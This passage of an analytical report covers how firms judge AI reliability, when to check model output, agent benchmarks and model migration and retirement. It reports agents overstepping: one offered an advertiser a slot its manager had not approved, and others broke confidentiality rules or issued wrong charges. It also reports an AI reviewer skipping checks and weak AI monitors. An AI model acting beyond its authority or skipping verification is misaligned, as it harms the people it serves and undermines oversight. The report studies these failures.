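If an eight-week legal review and 12 weeks of data work run at the same time, halving the review would not let the pilot start any sooner. Halving the data work would let it start four weeks sooner, when the review ends. A firm that blames its lawyers for a delay may therefore be speeding up the wrong step.

### How many pilots reach production

In August and September 2025, Deloitte asked 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries what percentage of their AI experiments had gone into production. A quarter said 40% or more. Neither 25% nor 40% is a success rate, because the average across companies could be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%. The average would be 10% if a quarter of the companies had moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and the rest none. It would be almost 55% if that quarter had moved all of them and the rest just under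 40%.

The respondents were also estimating, and all of them were directly involved in their companies' AI work. Fifty-four per cent expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months, more than twice the share that had already reached it. If three-month projects can take 18 months, many of these respondents were probably too optimistic. A company can also raise its rate by running fewer doubtful pilots, so a high percentage doesn't always indicate progress. For example, a company that tries 50 ideas and keeps five may be doing better than one that tries two and keeps one.

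The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. It stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which news coverage turned into a claim that 95% of pilots fail. The researchers had reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

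The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with AI tools built for a specific task. Sixty per cent had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, a success rate of four in five.

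The test of success was also demanding and vague. A task-specific tool counted as successfully implemented only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day could fail this test if nobody had measured what it saved. Ali and colleagues argue that the lack of visible results from company AI projects in general is largely a problem of measurement. They have their own evaluation system to promote, but their criticism fits the MIT figure well.

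The sample was also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three organisations, and with three successes the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 16%. The researchers described their figures as directionally accurate because they came from interviews, not company accounts. The people who answered the survey at conferences were not a random sample of firms' staff either.

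The research also ran for about six months, from January to June 2025. It found that the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from pilot to full implementation, while large companies took nine months or more. A large company that began a pilot during the study would still have been working on it when the study ended, and would have counted among the 95%.

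## How reliable a model must be before a firm hands it a task

A firm that tests a model before rollout has to decide what score is good enough. One global bank was willing to accept models that got 70% of the citations in a credit memo right, while Uber kept its reviewers at 90% accuracy. Both decisions can be sensible, because mistakes do more harm in some jobs than in others, and somebody may catch them first.

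### The break-even success rate

Let p be the share of tasks the AI gets right, H the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of the AI's attempt, v the cost of checking the result, and L the loss when a wrong result goes unnoticed.

Suppose a person checks every result and redoes the failures. The firm pays a + v on every task and H again on the ones that fail, so AI is cheaper than a person when

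a + v + (1 − p)H < H, or p > (a + v) / H

If nobody checks, the firm saves v but loses L on every failure. AI is then cheaper when

a + (1 − p)L < H, or p > 1 − (H − a) / L

Suppose a task costs $50 when a person does it, $1 when an AI attempts it, and $15 to check. With checking, using the AI saves money if it succeeds more than 32% of the time. Without checking, it has to succeed more than 95.1% of the time if an error costs $1,000, and more than 99.5% if an error costs $10,000. The table gives the average cost per task when an error costs $1,000.

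| Success rate | Person does the task | AI, every result checked | AI, nothing checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $41.00 | $501 |
| 90% | $50 | $21.00 | $101 |
| 97% | $50 | $17.50 | $31 |
| 99% | $50 | $16.50 | $11 |

At a 97% success rate, using the AI without checking its work costs less than using a person, but using it with checks costs even less. Dropping the check saves money only when p > 1 − v/(L − H), a threshold of 98.4% if an error costs $1,000 and 99.85% if it costs $10,000. A new model that raises the success rate from 90% to 97% would therefore save the firm only $3.50 a task, because the firm would still check everything. If an error costs $1,000, a further rise to 99% would save another $6.50 a task, because the firm could stop checking.

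OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula for checked work to a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5's attempt cost less than a dollar, so the break-even success rate was about 24%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's on 39% of tasks, so using it would have cut costs by about 15%. They preferred GPT-4o's work on 12.5% of tasks, so using it would have raised costs.

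Those scores are old, but the time and money spent on review also limit the savings from newer models. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that experts who review everything could work at most 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, even if every result were acceptable. Under the same conditions, the task in the $50 example would still cost at least $16, about a third as much.

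On some kinds of work, most current models fall short of even the lower threshold. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting on professional spreadsheet tasks in September 2026. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 got 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. Only Gemini would clear a 32% threshold, by about one standard error.

The formulas treat a failed attempt as worthless, but a person can often repair a draft faster than they could start again, so the threshold for checked work is lower than the formulas suggest. They also leave out the cost of integration. A firm that spends $500,000 connecting the AI to its systems and saves $29 a task needs about 17,000 tasks to get its money back.

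The formulas also assume that people make no mistakes. If employees let through errors on 2% of tasks, the firm already bears that loss, and the thresholds for using the model unchecked fall from 95.1% to 93.1% and from 99.5% to 97.5%. This adjustment matters most where errors are expensive.

L is an average, so a few very bad errors can dominate it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes. Experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its results as catastrophic, which is less than 2% of all tasks. This category includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If a firm used the results unchecked and each catastrophe cost $20,000, these errors alone would cost about as much as paying experts to do the tasks.

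### Checks that miss errors

The 32% threshold depends on a check that finds every failure. If it finds only a share s of them, the firm pays H to redo those and loses L on the rest, and AI pays when

p > 1 − (H − a − v) / (sH + (1 − s)L)

| Arrangement | Threshold if an error costs $1,000 | Threshold if an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check finds every failure | 32% | 32% |
| Check finds 90% of failures | 76.6% | 96.7% |
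| No check | 95.1% | 99.5% |

If a reviewer misses one failure in ten, the required success rate more than doubles, and when errors are expensive, review lowers that rate by less than three percentage points.

There are good reasons to expect reviewers to miss some errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automated systems. People who must approve step after step stop paying close attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose some of the skill they need to judge it. If this is right, s falls as reviewers get used to the system. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and much of its evidence on agents concerns programmers.

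Lijo re-analysed an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task they had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Because the task was chosen to trip up the model, the experiment shows how checking can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

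Firms can also have one model check another, which makes v very small. Lijo tested this with briefs containing nine financial figures each, planting an error in some of the briefs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them and could look up the correct numbers. Its instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the instructions gave that rate, no error got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped.

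The experiment was small, used one reviewing model and provides no direct evidence about people. But it suggests that a firm should measure the error rate on its own documents before telling a reviewer, human or AI, how much to trust the drafts.

### Proving that a model is good enough

A firm has to estimate a model's error rate from a sample. If experts audit k results and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Showing that the rate is below q with the same confidence therefore takes about 3/q audited results with no errors.

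In the $50 example, when an error costs $1,000, the firm can skip checks only if the error rate is below 4.9%. Proving that takes 60 audits with no errors, or about 95 with one error. When an error costs $10,000, the firm needs about 610 audits with no errors. A department that processes 50,000 invoices a year could collect that many in about three working days. One that drafts 100 contracts a year would need six years, and its supplier would have replaced the model many times by then. When stakes are high and volume is low, a firm may therefore keep a person in the process long after the model has become good enough.

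A model's observed error rate can be low without providing enough evidence that the model is reliable. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested a system that releases an answer only if an AI verifier scores it highly enough, and sends the rest to human experts. More than 10% of the released answers were wrong when the required score was 0.95, compared with 1.48% when it was a perfect 1.00. But when the method required statistical evidence that the error rate was below 5%, it approved none of the candidate settings in any of 30 trials, even with 800 expert evaluations.

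The questions were hard, so the system probably released few answers, and only released answers count as evidence about the error rate. If it released an answer in 5% of 800 evaluations, for instance, that would give only 40 answers. Ruling out a 5% error rate takes at least 59, even if all of them are correct.

### Errors over many steps

An agent must get every step of a task right to complete it. If each of the n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

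| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

To reach the 95.1% threshold on a 20-step task, an agent can make at most one error in about 400 steps. To reach 99.5%, it can make at most one in about 4,000.

This calculation understates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent gets 95% of steps right on the first try and repairs four out of five of its errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. An agent can redo a failed search or fix a program that won't run, but it can't take back an email that has already reached a customer.

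### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Language models can give different results when they repeat the same task, so a single attempt says little about how dependable they are. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. For one task with success rate p, the chances are

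pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure when the firm can easily recognise a good result, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of some code. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is a better measure for an agent that answers customers.

An average success rate cannot give either measure, because it hides how success varies between tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) use the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If its success rate were 35% on every task, it would solve 4% of tasks in all three of three attempts. With the uneven rates it solves 13%, nearly all of them easier tasks.

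### A simulated workday

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at the AI data company Mercor published in November 2026, measures both. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another language model. Each of the 100 tasks is technically easy, such as updating a schedule, but requires the agent to respect other people's authority and confidences. The tasks have 566 checks in total, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every check for that task. The researchers ran 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on every task.

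The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Among the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time.

In one task, the agent works as a television programming director, and a schedule change has left an advertiser without its slot. Astra passed every check on one of the three days. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not yet approved. On one of those days, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it. An evening review would have caught the mistake too late, so for tasks like this the review has to come before the agent acts.

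If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once and 32% every time. It actually solved 84% at least once and 50% every time, so its failures cluster in certain tasks. It solved 34% of tasks on some runs only and 16% on none.

Clustering helps a firm that can tell which tasks the model is likely to fail. With the example costs and a $1,000 loss per error, handing Astra all of this work unchecked would cost about $319 a task. If the firm gave Astra only the half it always solved, those successes continued, and people did the rest, the average would be about $25.50, compared with $50 for people alone. Clustering also means that retrying often doesn't help, because a second attempt at the hardest tasks also fails.

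### Which tasks are dependable

In CoworkerBench, agents passed on average 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can meet alone with the material it has, and 69.7% of the organisational checks, which depend on its relationship to other people. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks that concern discretion and fairness. On tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of their failed runs. The experiment on ServiceNow's platform found a similar split, with agents dependable on orders where the request contained nearly everything they needed.

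More capable models may not close this gap quickly. Raising the reasoning effort reduced failures to do something required by 30%, but reduced failures to avoid something forbidden by only 10%. Models' scores on most checks correlated strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (0.87), but their scores on confidentiality correlated much more weakly (0.30). The confidentiality result rests on 36 checks, and human reviewers and the AI grader disagreed about these more than about the others.

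Employees sometimes fail to hold back too, for example by promising a customer too much. Fifty-four professionals did some of the same workdays as the agents, and the average agent did about as well as they did on discretion and over 20 points better on everything else. The comparison is unfair to the people, who had to learn about an unfamiliar company on a clock running eight times faster than real time, so it doesn't show that agents outperform experienced staff in their own firms.

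The benchmark's pass rates are probably lower than a firm would see on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. A smaller bias raises the rates, since the AI grader was more lenient than the human reviewers in all eight cases where they disagreed about a whole run.

CoworkerBench also tested whether models can supervise this kind of work. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of them flagged only 22–38% of the failed runs. In the $50 example, a $1 review that catches 38% of failures would lower the reliability threshold only from 95.1% to 92.5%. A firm that wants cheap automated checking would first have to write down what the agent is not allowed to do.

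Choosing which tasks to give a model based on its past successes is risky. After three successes in three attempts, a firm can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 37%. In an example from Lijo, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and a firm runs each task ten times and keeps those with at least nine successes. The firm would label about 38% of the tasks reliable and estimate their success rate at 93%, when the true rate is still 80%. It can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to choose tasks and the other half to measure success.

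Milletarì and Kundu's work shows how to divide the testing budget. If a firm tests M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and the second term comes from luck within a task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. A rough calculation from Astra's three scores gives the 68.2% a standard error of about 3.8 points. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would reduce it to about 3.2, while 100 additional tasks would reduce it to 2.7. A firm that wants its overall success rate should therefore test more tasks, but one that wants to know which tasks to hand over has to repeat them.

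### The Princeton study

Success rates also don't show what kinds of failures an agent has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and splits them into 12 measures. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on these measures, using the 165 research and file-handling tasks in GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

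| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models, which often failed tasks they had solved on another run |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded the instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence became more accurate, but didn't consistently separate successes from failures |
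| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

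Predictability matters most for the cost of checking. Suppose each error costs a firm $1,000, and an agent gets 90 of 100 results right and marks 30 as doubtful. If those 30 include nine of the ten errors, checking only the doubtful results costs about $20 a task, compared with $21 for checking everything. If the agent's doubts are no better than chance, the 30 include only three errors, and the cost rises to $77. At these prices, even a good warning signal saves little compared with checking everything, and a poor one does not justify less review.

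Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of their paper that covered 14 models. One possibility is that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. In the $50 example, a model with those accuracies would break even if each error cost $49,000 or $4.9 million, respectively. That accuracy requirement is reasonable for an industrial plant but much too strict for most office work.

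A reviewer of that earlier version on PREreview, a site for public comments on research papers, recommends the work but criticises how it combines its measures. The overall score gives consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight, although a bank and a research assistant would have different priorities. The reviewer also objects that the two tests are general-purpose, that the agents report their own confidence, and that a language model of uncertain reliability judges the harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and keep safety out of the overall score so that an average can't hide rare disasters.

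The measurements also have problems. The researchers dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in them, which left a small sample of 26. They used only one set of agent software for each test. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always fails therefore scores a perfect 1, which is deliberate because the score is meant to be independent of accuracy. But with only five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the least consistent models look slightly more consistent than they are.

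Kapoor and Narayanan have long argued that AI will affect the economy gradually, and slow progress in reliability fits that view. They report choosing their measures before running the experiments, which limits how much their expectations could have shaped the result. The newest models they tested are older than Astra. But on a third of CoworkerBench's tasks, Astra succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the inconsistency remains.

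*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton measures to five successive OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on a test where accuracy was no longer informative. It argues that such measures can keep an old test useful. If so, a firm with one fixed set of test tasks could keep learning about new models even after they all score near the top.

### How firms limit and check their agents

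Few firms publish the success rates they require, but a study of working agents shows how they limit the damage from errors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Berkeley, IBM, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and other institutions, draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilots. The organisations ranged from start-ups to global companies, so the results don't describe large firms alone.

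In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a five-step run about 95%, so short runs limit the buildup of errors. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also fixed the order of the steps in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't choose a different plan.

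Other limits reduce the damage from an error. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes a report, but cannot change the running system, and an engineer decides what to do. Other teams let an agent make changes only in an isolated copy, where automatic tests run before anything reaches the real system. About half the agents served their company's own employees. Several teams had started there because a wrong answer does less damage when it goes to a colleague than to a customer, and the colleague can report it.

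Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the output and 52% used a language model as a judge, often together with people. In some of the teams interviewed, the judge scored each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets a firm notice when the judge has given a bad answer a high score.

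Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and comparisons between versions. Without such a set it is hard to estimate p, let alone show that it is above 95%. Some teams had good reasons for not having one. An insurer may learn that an agent was wrong only when a claim fails months later, and one team spent months collecting and labelling examples. A firm without a test set can't tell whether it could safely stop checking the model's work, so it keeps its reviewers.

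Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and at events about agents, and their main results exclude agents that never reached a pilot. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, when the strongest models that teams named were Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and firms may have allowed longer runs since then. The survey is better evidence for how firms handle unreliable agents than for how many steps they allow today.

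Rabanser and colleagues suggest that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to production. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms similarly set minimum results before they begin repeated test runs, and report each measure separately so that a high success rate could not make up for breaking rules. Setting minimums in advance also stops a team from lowering them after a disappointing trial. A bank could derive the minimum success rate from its own costs, but it would need a separate limit for unauthorised actions, because an agent that succeeds often enough could still promise a customer something the bank has to honour.

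## Replacing a model that is already in use

A firm that moves to a newer model has to measure its success rate again, because it fitted everything else to the old one: the prompt (the written instructions sent with each request), the code that reads the answers, the tools an agent may call, the test questions, the budget and the risk department's approval. Tasks that used to succeed can fail with the newer model, even if it is better on average.

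### What a new model can break

Tursio sells software that turns ordinary questions into database searches, using an average of 33 language-model calls per question. It built the product on GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 for long texts, and had to switch models because OpenAI scheduled that version's shutdown for June 2025. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts, which had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

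If each of the 33 calls had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, only about half of all questions would be answered without an error. Tursio doesn't say whether a test covers one call or a whole question, so the share of questions with errors may have been much smaller.

Many failures happened because the old prompts left requirements unstated. For example, a question about change "over time" needs results in date order, but GPT-4.1, which follows instructions more literally, did not sort them. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not read. The team rewrote the prompts with an exact output format, explicit rules and worked examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. GPT-4-32k had already passed all of these tests, so they could reveal where a newer model did worse but not where it did better.

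*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures how often a newer model misjudges the relevance of a search result that the older model judged correctly. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 gave a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The rate was 22.6% when moving from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. However, keeping the older model can mean losing more correct judgements than upgrading does. Moving from Meta's Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, but moving back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

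Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and its successor fails 40 of those but solves 120 of the other 200. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but if staff had stopped checking the kinds of task the old model always solved, some of the 40 new errors will go out unnoticed.

The firm can't easily tell in advance which tasks the new model will do worse than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to an answer worked better for harder mathematics and code. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), said it was "impossible to prevent regression" for every prompt, especially those that developers had tuned to an older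 model's quirks.

Other changes stop a request from working. Since October 2026 Anthropic's newest API version has rejected any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how much answers vary. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, developers can no longer write the opening words of the model's answer for it, a common way of controlling the format. Agents are more exposed to such changes because they depend on named tools. Google replaced its Antigravity agent on 17 September 2026 and closed the old one 18 days later. The replacement renamed the tools for reading and writing files and changed how they edit, so a firm that ran those tools on its own computers had to rewrite the code behind them.

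Costs can change even if the price per token doesn't. From 15 December 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon at the same rates, but it warns that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks. Carbon's introductory price ended on 30 November, when its rates doubled. A firm that calculated its break-even success rate in mid-November would have to recalculate it.

### A migration, step by step

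Verint, which sells software for call centres, has published an unusually detailed account of one migration. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions, mainly to help call-centre staff during customer conversations. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that such migrations happen about every 12 months and affect every product built on the retiring model. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models.

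| Step | What Verint did | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Admitted only models that had passed checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability | 11 |
| Output format | Dropped two that could not reliably produce the structured answers the product needs | 9 |
| Correctness | Dropped three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model | 6 |
| Speed | Dropped one that took much longer to answer | 5 |
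| Region and price | Chose a combination that covered every region | 2 |

The correctness step was the hardest, because Verint's automatic grader, itself a language model, made mistakes. On the company's own questions it accepted 90.5% of the answers that people had judged right and 37.5% of those they had judged wrong. If a model's true accuracy is c, this grader passes

0.905c + 0.375(1 − c) = 0.375 + 0.53c

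of its answers. A ten-point gain in true accuracy raises the pass rate by only about five points. Verint therefore had three people grade 146 answers by hand, and used their grades to estimate each model's true accuracy and the uncertainty around it. It can reuse the grades when it next compares models on the same questions.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated accuracy, but it cost more and was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint compared. Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the cheapest of the five, as its main model, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files. Both did better than the old model. Rules about where data must be kept can also leave a customer with no obvious replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker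 of a family wellness application explains that its data must stay in Canada, where the recommended newer models did not seem to be available.

Verint also tried rewriting its prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better than the original, so Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well. Tursio's prompts carried over less well, probably because its software needs an exact, machine-readable result from many calls in a row, whereas Verint's service mostly writes sentences. A firm can easily check whether its old prompt still works by running it on the new model first. Tursio now does this with 110 questions based on its customers' queries, rewrites only the prompts that fail, and repeats the test until they all pass.

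The last step is to move live traffic to the new model. OpenAI advises customers to first send the same representative requests to the old and new models and compare answers, speed and cost. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends "pinning" the model, or naming one dated version in every request so that the supplier can't substitute another. Pinning protects the firm only until the supplier retires that version. The paper also recommends watching for sudden changes in the results.

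### New models arrive faster than old ones leave

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analysed language-model calls recorded by the company's monitoring software for more than 1,000 customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of these organisations in its first month. But in March 2026, 19% still used the older Sonnet 4.5 and 22% used GPT-4o, which was also the most common model in that month's recorded calls. GPT-4o was then almost two years old, and OpenAI had already removed it from ordinary chats in ChatGPT.

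The 17% and the traces measure different things. An organisation can count towards the 17% because one engineer tried the new model, while a few customers with heavy traffic could be enough to put GPT-4o at the top of the traces. The figures are consistent with firms trying new models on a small scale and leaving established work on old ones, but Datadog did not track whether individual systems switched.

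Datadog acknowledges that its customers take software infrastructure more seriously and use cloud services more than most companies do. They come in all sizes, so the figures don't describe large firms alone. Since they already pay to monitor their models, they are probably quicker than average to test a new one, and the typical firm may keep old models longer.

Using several models can be a sensible choice rather than a sign of neglect, as when a firm sorts documents with a cheap model and writes reports with an expensive one. Datadog's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* (2026) reports that 69% of companies use three or more models. Each extra model needs its own tests, though Datadog has an interest in stressing this burden because it sells tools for managing it.

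### Retirement dates

Developers don't keep old models running indefinitely. The table gives recent dates for the developers' own services.

| Model | Announcement | End of service | Notice | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 days | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | Fail |
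| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, though it can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, and a user complained on OpenAI's community forum of a shutdown "without required notice". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises only 60 days, but it also lists the earliest date each current model could be retired, usually a year after release. A firm can therefore usually plan on a year of use if it adopts a Claude model on release day, but may have to start replacing it almost at once if it adopts it ten months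 later.

Google's customers have had the least certainty. On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would continue "until further notice". It deprecated two of them 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and by 8 October it was sending that model's requests to version 3.8.

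Rerouting prevents an outage, but the firm's work then runs on a model it may not have tested. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro also changes which requests the API accepts, so some calls may still fail. A bank that tests every model before first use would have had 14 days to examine Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model's retirement date can also depend on who sells it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, sets each model's retirement date 18 months after launch and closes the model to new customers after 12. It scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. Finished applications tend to change models sooner still. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although Enterprise customers could use it in their custom assistants until 3 April. In *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026),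 GitHub gave users of its Copilot coding assistant 25 days' notice and warned that a company's administrators might first have to enable the replacement.

Evidence on how software owners handle shutdown dates comes mainly from open-source applications, which are a poor stand-in for a large firm's systems. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 3,933 code changes connected with retired models and estimated that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. Human reviewers classed only 40% of a sample of these late changes as repairs to something broken, so the 82% figure overstates how many applications failed in use. Notice made a large difference. After Anthropic's retirements, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that closed after a full year's warning. Replacing that service meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged people to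 plan.

Some software hid the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything after its model was retired. Experience did not make developers plan ahead. In the 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown. A large firm that keeps a list of its models and puts somebody in charge of it should do better, but Kim's data can't show whether it does.

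### When skipping releases makes sense

Between the day a model comes out and the day its predecessor retires, a firm can choose when to switch. Suppose each switch costs K, and every month of a model's age adds g to the monthly loss from not having the newest one. If the firm switches every T months, the loss climbs steadily from zero to gT and averages gT/2. The total cost per month is

K/T + gT/2

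This is lowest when K/T² = g/2, so the best interval is

T = √(2K/g)

Suppose, with invented figures, that K is $600,000 and g is $20,000. The best interval is then √60, or about 7.7 months. With a new release every two months, roughly the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, the firm would adopt about one release in four.

| Switch every | Switching cost per month | Average monthly loss from an older model | Total per month |
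|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $300,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| 4 months | $150,000 | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| 8 months | $75,000 | $80,000 | $155,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| 18 months | $33,000 | $180,000 | $213,000 |

Taking every release costs twice as much as taking one in four, while switching once a year costs only about 10% more than the best interval. A firm that is unsure of its figures therefore loses less by switching somewhat too rarely than by following every release. Taking every release would be worthwhile only if the firm cut the cost of a switch to $40,000, a fifteenth of what it was.

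The formula does not include the time between releases. If a developer spreads the same improvement over twice as many releases, the firm should skip more of them. Some of the delay between release and use in large firms therefore reflects good management.

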